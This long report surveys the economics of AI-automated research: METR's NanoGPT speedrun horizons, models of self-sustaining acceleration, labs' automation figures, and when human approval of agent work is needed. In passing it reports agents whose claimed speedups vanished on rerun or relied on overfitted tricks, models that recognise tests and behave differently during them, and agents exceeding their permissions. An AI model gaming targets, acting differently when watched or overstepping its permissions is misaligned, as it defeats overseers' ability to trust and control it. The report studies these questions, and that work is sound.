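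METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Each new record is usually slightly faster than the last, so it's possible to estimate what an extra 1 percent improvement costs.

To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 140 hours on improvements totalling 9.8 percent, or roughly 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record, and got a similar figure after correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate. METR settled on 16 hours per 1 percent improvement, which it values at about \$2,500.

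Six AI models then started from a record that was set in March 2026. Each could spend up to \$10,000 over five days on tokens and GPU time. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, partly because the harness gave the agents constant access to 32 GPUs, which they used inefficiently.

Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. Their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. The other four had horizons between \$600 and \$3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a verified improvement of about 1.5 percent. Achieving that would take about \$3,750 of human work, and \$10,000 of human work should produce an improvement of about 4 percent.

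A sensible buyer would stop paying for the agent well before the horizon. Suppose an agent gets a 1 percent improvement for its first \$500 and needs another \$2,800 to gain a further 0.32 percent. The first step costs \$2,000 less than a person would charge, but the second costs \$2,000 more, which wipes out the saving. METR measures "cost saving" at the point where the next dollar buys as much improvement from a person as from the agent.

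The horizon depends a great deal on the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | \$120 | \$160 |
| \$2,500 | \$3,300 | \$2,300 |
| \$10,000 | \$14,400 | \$9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the human cost lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. METR's central figure may also be too low. One of the two contributors spent about 500 more hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas in general. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average of about 24 hours that the two reported. The human cost figure also leaves out GPU costs, which totaled only \$3,000 to \$4,000 for each contributor.

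However, the contest's maintainer judged that only about 60 percent of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and half of that from GPT-5.5 came from changes he would accept. Many of the other changes were tricks fitted too closely to the exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before the finish.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become…* notes that the test behind these results left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Even stronger models have appeared since. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 used experimental compute much more efficiently than Opus 4.8. A new NanoGPT test would probably give longer horizons, but nobody has published one.

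The measure will stop working at some point because it assumes that an agent's returns diminish faster than a person's, so that the two curves cross. If agents keep improving a program as steadily as people do, and at a lower cost, people won't be the better choice at any budget. METR tested agents working alone. A person who uses an agent for the easy gains and then takes over might do better than either, but the study did not measure this.

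### Cheaper capability, more expensive models

Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the price of a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year on the benchmarks where it has been measured. The price of the most capable model has meanwhile risen, so buyers save money only if they are content with last year's performance and switch to a cheaper model.

If all the compute for a FARS paper became five to ten times cheaper, the paper would cost \$110 to \$220 instead of \$1,120. But a usable paper would still cost about \$9,000 to \$10,000, down from \$17,700, because the cost of review wouldn't change.

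The saving could be even smaller, because the measured fall is in the price of using models, not the price of a GPU-hour. If experiments make up 80 percent of a bill and only the other 20 percent becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls by 18 percent. Agents that need fewer experiments would save more.

A new model can also cost less per task even if its tokens are no cheaper. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Opus 5 scores twice as high as Opus 4.8 on one benchmark at a lower cost per task, partly because it wastes less effort on dead ends.

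Paying more for a better model can make sense when most papers fail. Suppose a new model tripled the compute cost of a FARS paper to \$3,360, and review still cost \$900 per paper. A usable paper would cost less overall than before if more than 24 percent of papers passed. In the original deployment, 11.4 percent did.

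## What very large compute budgets buy

AI companies have the largest budgets for automated research, and they spend much of the money on improving their own models. This clearly buys them more code and experiments, but it is much less certain that progress speeds up in proportion. Agents may run short of compute for experiments, and each improvement in AI may do less than the last to speed up the next one.

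### Compute and labour

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research on algorithms, the methods that determine how much an AI system can do with a given amount of compute. They use a production function, which is a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of existing algorithms, F is research effort and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. If λ is below 1, people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the pace takes four times the effort.

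Research effort combines compute for experiments (K) with labour (L), which can come from people or agents:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The weight γ determines how much compute (K) counts relative to labour (L). The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, weighted equally. It then adds agents while its experimental compute stays the same.

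| Labour | Effort if σ = 0 | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |

Research effort has a ceiling when σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5, a hundred times the labour achieves barely more than ten times the labour does, because the agents have too few experiments to learn from. If σ is above 1, effort keeps growing as labour is added, because agents can make up for running fewer experiments by designing and selecting them more carefully.

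Whitfill and Wu use the formula to ask whether AI could improve itself explosively with a fixed stock of chips. They assume an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, and the copies then look for better algorithms. If σ is above 1, progress can become explosive when φ + λ is above 1, which earlier studies consider possible. If σ is below 1, progress can become explosive only when φ alone is above 1. But a φ above 1 would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have produced explosive progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

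### Two estimates from the same data

Nobody can observe research effort directly, so Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what companies buy. If researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 2.58 will use about six times as much compute per employee, while a company with a σ of zero won't change the ratio.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but include only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. In the basic version of the model, σ is 2.58, so compute and labour are good substitutes.

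The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments the company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without a matching increase in experiments.

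The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper while models became much larger. If the price of compute falls to a tenth and the leading models need a hundred times as much of it, compute is much cheaper relative to labour, but a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. The first estimate uses the price of compute and implies that companies bought more because it was cheap. The second uses the cost of a full-size experiment and implies that companies kept paying as experiments became more expensive because they had no substitute.

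The second estimate rests on especially weak data. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10 percent. Replacing one third with a different constant ratio of research to training compute wouldn't affect either estimate, but a ratio that changed over the years would.

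The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results as similar in every check, but an estimate below 1 suggests complements rather than substitutes, though 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure.

Both are also on Cunningham's team, which calls the findings inconclusive. The team suggests a better test, in which companies would randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each research group gets. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

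### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues take a broader approach. They ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The condition is a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the term is about 1. For the third term, the team measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index.

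The middle term therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. At that rate, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points to the index, and this raises research productivity by about 1 percent, enough to produce the next 1 percent improvement.

The team estimates that the figure is actually about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a later Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded, over the 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain.

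At 9 percent, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.6 percent, then about 0.3 percent, so the process fades unless people or new chips add to it. The fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from the staff's own impressions. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the recent gain per point is larger.

The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, as one estimate the team cites suggests, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and AI would already have passed it. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than the team assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation can't establish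 whether AI companies have passed the threshold, but it shows what they would need to measure to find out.

Even if the condition holds for a while, the acceleration may not last. If two steps of training a model each use half the compute and agents can improve only one of them, the total compute can fall by no more than half. Some algorithms also improve results only in very large models, so progress on them would stall without more chips.

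### Gains that agents can reach

Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as a single quantity. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, distinguish between easy and difficult discoveries. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. The model has one equation:

gains left = share within reach × e^(−human search − agent search) + share out of reach × e^(−human search)

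Search here means the amount of money spent multiplied by the rate at which that spending produces gains. Agents affect only the amount spent, so spending more on them does not reduce the rate.

In an invented example, a program has 100 possible improvements, and agents can find 60 of them. Every \$1,000 of human work finds about 5 percent of the remaining improvements, and agents search ten times as fast for the same money.

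| Budget | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone | Found with the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$5,000 | 55 | 22 | 55 |
| \$10,000 | 60 | 39 | 65 |
| \$20,000 | 60 | 63 | 79 |
| \$40,000 | 60 | 86 | 92 |

The best plan is to spend roughly the first \$5,200 on agents and the rest on people. Doubling an agent budget of \$10,000 gains almost nothing. Cunningham and Shetty judged that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-optimized program as much as a person could in a week to a month. Running the agent twice would not double that improvement.

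The evidence here comes mostly from early 2026. In an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut the training time by around 11 percent. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a new training method called Muon, invented by humans, cut the time by 21 percent, while two changes made with AI systems saved about 1 percent each.

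METR's later test on the same speedrun fits the model, because agents were good value only up to a few thousand dollars. But newer AI models seem to stall later. In TasteVal, the benchmark that gives people and models the same compute for experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn found that 21 percent of GPT-5's runs were still improving their answer after 30 of the 40 GPU-hours, compared with 43 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's runs.

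A new model can find improvements that earlier models missed, so a company that keeps releasing better models may never notice that progress with any single model stalls. Agents could keep improving AI without people if each generation's discoveries led to a bigger improvement than the previous generation's did. That depends on how many fairly easy discoveries remain, which nobody knows.

### Capability and efficiency

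In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

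Research tasks depend on each other, so the ones that only people can do limit how much the rest can contribute. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even an unlimited supply of agents can raise research output no more than about sixfold. If AI can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370-fold.

When agents learn to do new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. So in addition to more capable agents, it needs efficiency gains to get more agent labour out of those chips.

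Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Sustained acceleration needs a factor of 2, so efficiency is close to the threshold. His central estimate for capability is well above its own threshold. When he varied the inputs across the published range, efficiency and capability both met their thresholds in 49 percent of simulations. He stresses that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

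A more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations. Better data on how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than data on all the other inputs combined. However, the model leaves out experimental compute, which may be the scarcest input.

### Can better judgment replace experiments?

TasteVal is relevant to the shortage of experimental compute because a model that gets the same result from half the GPU-hours has, in effect, twice the compute. At the recent doubling time of about three months, this advantage would grow 16-fold in a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If TasteVal's trend continued and applied to frontier research, better judgment would increase effective experimental compute much faster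 than new chips would.

Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how well models predict the results of experiments, since a laboratory can skip an experiment if it already knows the outcome. They gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs, along with the earlier results from each run, and asked them to predict the scores. Compared with guessing the previous score, the best models remove about half of the removable error. At the current pace, models would remove 90 percent of it by late 2030. Models can therefore already replace some experiments with thinking, but they still have to run most of those whose results matter.

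To see what the trend would mean for self-sustaining acceleration, Jaffe and Sherburn added it to the formula of Cunningham and colleagues. On TasteVal, each point on the capabilities index makes experimental compute about 15 percent more effective. It also raises the agents' productivity as much as adding 15 to 30 percent more agents would. The total gain is an average of these two effects, weighted by the laboratory's spending on compute and agents, and it must exceed 15 percent for acceleration to sustain itself.

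Suppose a fully automated laboratory spends 60 percent of its budget on experiments and 40 percent on agents. If a point is worth 25 percent more agents, the total gain is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 25 = 19 percent, which is above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If people instead account for a third of the budget, experiments for half and agents for a sixth, the gain is about 12 percent, which is below the threshold.

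So a shortage of experimental compute would not necessarily stop an acceleration. This result assumes that AI directs every experiment, that no research money goes to people, and that skill on TasteVal's small, quickly scored tasks carries over to experiments on thousands of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn call their calculations naive extrapolations. Using the same trend in a separate forecasting model moves the median date for superintelligent AI from mid-2030 to late 2028.

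### What the companies report

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, which had been its goal for that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

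By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as a day. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than \$600 of inference compute a day, and the top tenth used more than \$7,000 each. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than \$150,000 and \$1.75 million a year, respectively. These figures use customer prices, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower.

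The hours don't measure how much research the agents did. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, which OpenAI does not claim, labour would be 4.1 times its previous level. With fixed compute and equal weights in Whitfill and Wu's formula, research effort would be multiplied by 2.3 if σ is 2.58 and by 1.6 if σ is 0.5, and would not change if σ is zero.

People still steer much of the work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a very small share of the agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so agents alone don't explain the record.

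One episode suggests that OpenAI has more experiments waiting than chips to run them. In August the company restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, for security reasons. Over the following week, the compute used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Researchers moved other projects onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divides the work into 378 categories, weights them by staff time and rates how far AI has automated each. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. People supervised the work that Claude led, so 26 percent is not the share that could continue without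 staff.

If that share did count as fully automated, research output in Tadepalli's model would grow by a factor of at most about 2.2, however many agents Anthropic ran. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps people with the tasks it doesn't lead.

Anthropic's coding figures are much higher. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Nobody suggests that the company's research sped up as much. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck there, an example of Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half the time on a project, agents that write it instantly can only double the project's speed.

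Google DeepMind has given different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One Gemini 4 model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

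Both accounts could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need a growing contribution from AI just to maintain its pace. Agents could therefore contribute a lot without progress speeding up, and the index would stay steady. Comparing teams that use agents with similar teams that don't would come closer to settling the question, but none of the three companies has published such a comparison.

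### Who can afford it

A university group of 20 people that used agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher would pay about \$3 million a year at customer prices. If it used them as much as OpenAI's heaviest users, it would pay \$35 million a year. Few groups could afford either amount. They can still do a good deal with less money, at least in theoretical fields, where Gusev and Bernal Neira produced material for 45 papers with subscriptions that cost \$800 a month.

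Universities are at a greater disadvantage when a question needs large experiments. A university group can test an idea on one GPU, but it can't check whether the idea still works in a model the size of Astra. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is closer to the truth, better agents will do little to close this gap. Universities also have to wait for models to go on sale, while the companies that build them use their newest ones internally.

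Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access and large inference budgets could reinforce each other. A company with a better model can use it to do more research and build a better successor, and can also earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, although outside investors still pay for most of their spending. They warn that a rapid acceleration could turn a small technical lead into a very large difference in power.

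Diminishing returns would help companies that are behind. If agents soon exhaust the easy discoveries, a rival can make most of the same ones a year later, when models of the same ability cost a fifth to a tenth as much. A lead would last longer if each new model could make discoveries that older ones couldn't, however much was spent on running them.

Countries face the same uncertainty on a larger scale. If agents can replace experiments, a country with few chips could do a lot of AI research by renting good models, provided their owners allowed it. If agents can't, the countries with the most data centres will keep their advantage. Money alone may not be enough to build those centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 projects being cancelled in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have dropped \$85 billion of projects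 over three years.

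## When a person should have to approve

By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were working about three hours for every hour of human research at the company. Nobody could read and approve everything agents do at that pace, so a rule requiring human approval has to cover only the decisions that matter most. Gusev and Bernal Neira would choose them partly by how much harm a result could do and whether anyone could undo it. How hard a mistake is to find also matters, because even reversible damage keeps growing until somebody notices it.

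A research decision is high-stakes if it could cause serious harm that people are unlikely to find and repair in time. Deleting a laboratory's main dataset does little damage if there is a good backup, and using up a cheap reagent is irreversible but trivial, so neither decision is high-stakes.

| Decision | Can people undo it? | Possible harm | Finding a mistake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting an experiment on a dangerous pathogen | Not after an escape | Illness and death well beyond the laboratory | An escape may go unnoticed until people fall ill |
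| Giving patients an untested treatment | Often not | Injury or death | Side effects can take years to appear |
| Releasing a dangerous method | Not once others have copied it | Depends on who uses it, and may be very large | Users may be impossible to trace |
| Training a more capable AI model | People can delete the model, but not undo what it has done | Potentially very wide | Tests may miss dangerous behaviour |
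| Rerunning a simulation with a new setting | Yes | Some wasted compute | Easy, by running it again |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI models are hard to check because they increasingly recognize tests and behave differently during them. Their examples of high-stakes decisions at AI companies are launching or scaling up a training run, dividing compute among teams, and deploying a model. Dividing compute fits the definition least well, since a company can change the division next month. The stakes may also rise, because if AI research speeds up, training the next model could increase capabilities much more than it does today.

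A person who judges each step separately can miss the harm a project could do. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, warn that a user can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. An approver therefore needs to know what the whole project is for.

### Where a person can step in

A person can hold up a project at five points, and each prevents different problems.

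| Point | What the person decides | What this can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The question and the limits | Harmful or pointless projects | Mistakes in carrying out the work |
| Approving the plan | The methods and experiments | Foreseeable hazards and weak designs | Departures from the plan |
| Releasing resources | Money, compute, materials and laboratory access | Physical harm and runaway spending | Misuse of resources the agents already have |
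| Judging results | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Action based on a false result | Harm done during the experiment |
| Deciding on publication | What to release, and to whom | The spread of a dangerous method | Someone else producing the same result |

The timing of approval matters because even a careful review of results cannot prevent an accident during the experiment. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of ways that working with agents can fail, includes cases in which people get control back only after consequential actions have begun or finished.

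Approval is probably easiest to enforce when resources are released, because an agent without pathogen samples can't experiment on them. In Ginkgo's work with GPT-5, the model suggested extra reagents and the staff decided which ones to buy. The largest computations also need hardware that few organizations can supply. Pure mathematics requires far fewer resources that could be withheld.

An organization can write these points into what Chan and colleagues call a permission list, which states what agents may do alone and what needs human review or approval. Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that use a web browser, makes a similar distinction. The agent has to ask permission only before irreversible actions, such as making a payment, but users can edit its plan before it starts and take over the browser at any time.

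People sometimes need to revise a goal after the work has started. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use Magentic-UI and found that the users' idea of a correct answer often changed as the agent worked. In a research project that runs for weeks, someone may need to revise the question after seeing the early results.

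### Why have a person at all?

The most familiar reason to require a person's approval is that agents make mistakes without noticing them. A person has a different background and may catch an error that several models share. But human reviewers also miss most of the errors that researchers plant in manuscripts. If agents become better reviewers, the same reason will support having another agent do the review instead. The risk of undetected errors is a reason to use whichever checks catch the most, and the best checks may change with each new model.

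Misuse is harder to leave to ordinary review because correct results can be dangerous. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a drug-discovery model that proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours after researchers redirected it to seek toxicity. A reviewer who checked only whether the predictions were accurate and new would have had no reason to object. Someone has to ask separately whether a result should be produced or released.

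The strongest objection to such a rule is that it binds only people who accept it. Anyone running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can remove its safeguards, and the person approving a project may be the one who wants to misuse it. These are good reasons to control dangerous materials as well and to have someone outside the project make the decision. The rule is still worth keeping because a well-meaning laboratory can release something dangerous by accident.

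Responsibility is another reason to require approval. An AI system can't pay damages or lose a licence, so a person or an institution has to answer for what it does. But they can answer for it without approving every result, just as the head of a hospital answers for thousands of blood tests that she never sees. Requiring more signatures may even weaken responsibility because, as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, a signature looks the same whether or not the signer read the work.

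Research goals also depend on values. Stanford HAI's *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center* reports a conference speaker's view that AI changes which problems people can solve, but not which ones matter. Agents can propose goals too, and people disagree about values, so human approval means the approval of particular people. Even so, it seems better for those people to choose openly than for the choice to pass by default to agents and the few organizations that run them. This supports human control over the goal, but gives little reason for a person to approve each experiment that follows.

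A field also needs people who understand it well enough to notice when it is going wrong, and it can't quickly replace them if it stops training them. Approving an agent's work may be a poor way for people to keep their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. In one experiment that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, students with unrestricted access to a model did better on their exercises but worse once they lost access. People probably keep their skills by doing some of the research themselves.

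Agents sometimes exceed their permissions, which is a reason to have a person approve important actions. However, limits that the agent can't change are a more dependable safeguard than a person's attention.

### Too much autonomy, or too much supervision

Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, argues that science doesn't need autonomous systems. He thinks human values are too contested to build reliably into a machine. He also argues that people who report an opaque system's findings will know too little about how it reached them to explain the uncertainties. He would put "AI in the loop" instead of humans, using it to check and strengthen research that people do.

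Hosseini also says that claims about savings leave out the cost of supervising these systems and checking their output. He is right about at least some systems, since reviewing the output of Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarms would cost far more than producing it did. His point about opacity is weaker for systems that save their plans, code and logs, because these records can make their work easier to audit than a person's. He wrote in June 2026, before that year's biggest AI results in mathematics. Those results make it harder to argue that autonomous systems have little to offer.

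Others accept some autonomy but want safeguards first. In 2024, Tang and colleagues proposed training and licensing the users of scientific agents, auditing usage logs and supervising the agents' use of tools. Some of the weaknesses they described were specific to the models of the time, but their concern about agents handling dangerous chemicals applies to stronger models too.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI" that develops theories and answers questions but isn't an agent. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by judging whether a question or an answer poses an unacceptable risk. To do that reliably, it would have to be at least as capable as the agent it was checking. The paper acknowledges that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, and that technical measures would not be enough without laws and international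 agreements.

By contrast, Gusev and Bernal Neira found that their involvement mostly made their agents stop and wait. If each approval takes two hours to arrive, an agent that needs one after every 30 minutes of work would be idle 80 percent of the time, while an agent that needs one after every 40 hours of work would be idle less than 5 percent of the time.

But their agents worked mainly on theory, where a mistake usually wastes a reader's time. The agents also had full access to the machine they ran on, and the two researchers say they gave security less thought than it deserved. Their experience is a good argument against stopping often for approval when people can check the work later, but it is weak evidence about laboratories that handle pathogens. The two researchers still want people to set the goals, to be able to stop a run, and to stay involved where a correct result could be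 dangerous.

### Do people catch what agents get wrong?

An approval step helps only if the approver sometimes refuses, and for the right reasons. Automation bias makes this less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as relying too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information. The report also describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Refusing an agent's plan usually takes more effort than approving it.

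In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that resembles approving an agent's work. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The code was correct in two tasks, failed the visible tests in two, and passed those tests but broke one of the requirements in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

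Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 percent. They fixed 27.8 percent in the first round and 51.4 percent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Practice may also explain some of the improvement. In 79 percent of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

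More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7 percent, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They may have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect after finding it, so the difference doesn't prove that longer reviews catch more.

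Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. The samples are small, and the tasks were much simpler than research. Still, a person approving research plans would face the same difficulty if most of the agent's plans were good and the bad ones looked much like the good ones.

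Presenting an agent's work more clearly can save a reviewer time without improving the decision. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In another of the team's studies, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A well-argued research plan could mislead an approver in the same way.

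The effect can be strong even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The suggestions were staged, and a real product might be wrong much less often, so the drop may not be the same size in normal practice.

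People with a stake in the result may be better approvers than some experiments suggest. Among the studies reviewed by the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found a much weaker effect or none. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research has only begun to examine how people oversee AI in real settings.

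### When the machine is the better judge

A person can also make a decision worse by overruling a system that was right. The largest comparison, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combines 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

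| Comparison | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the human-AI team did worse than the better of the two alone. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. In another, classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In over 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, as an approver would.

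Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

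Later results are somewhat better for human-AI teams. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested workflows in which the AI gave either a first or a second opinion. Both workflows improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), but the teams still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model beat 78 percent of them on one measure of accuracy. Giving the radiologists the model's advice did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes letting the AI handle the cases where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to doctors.

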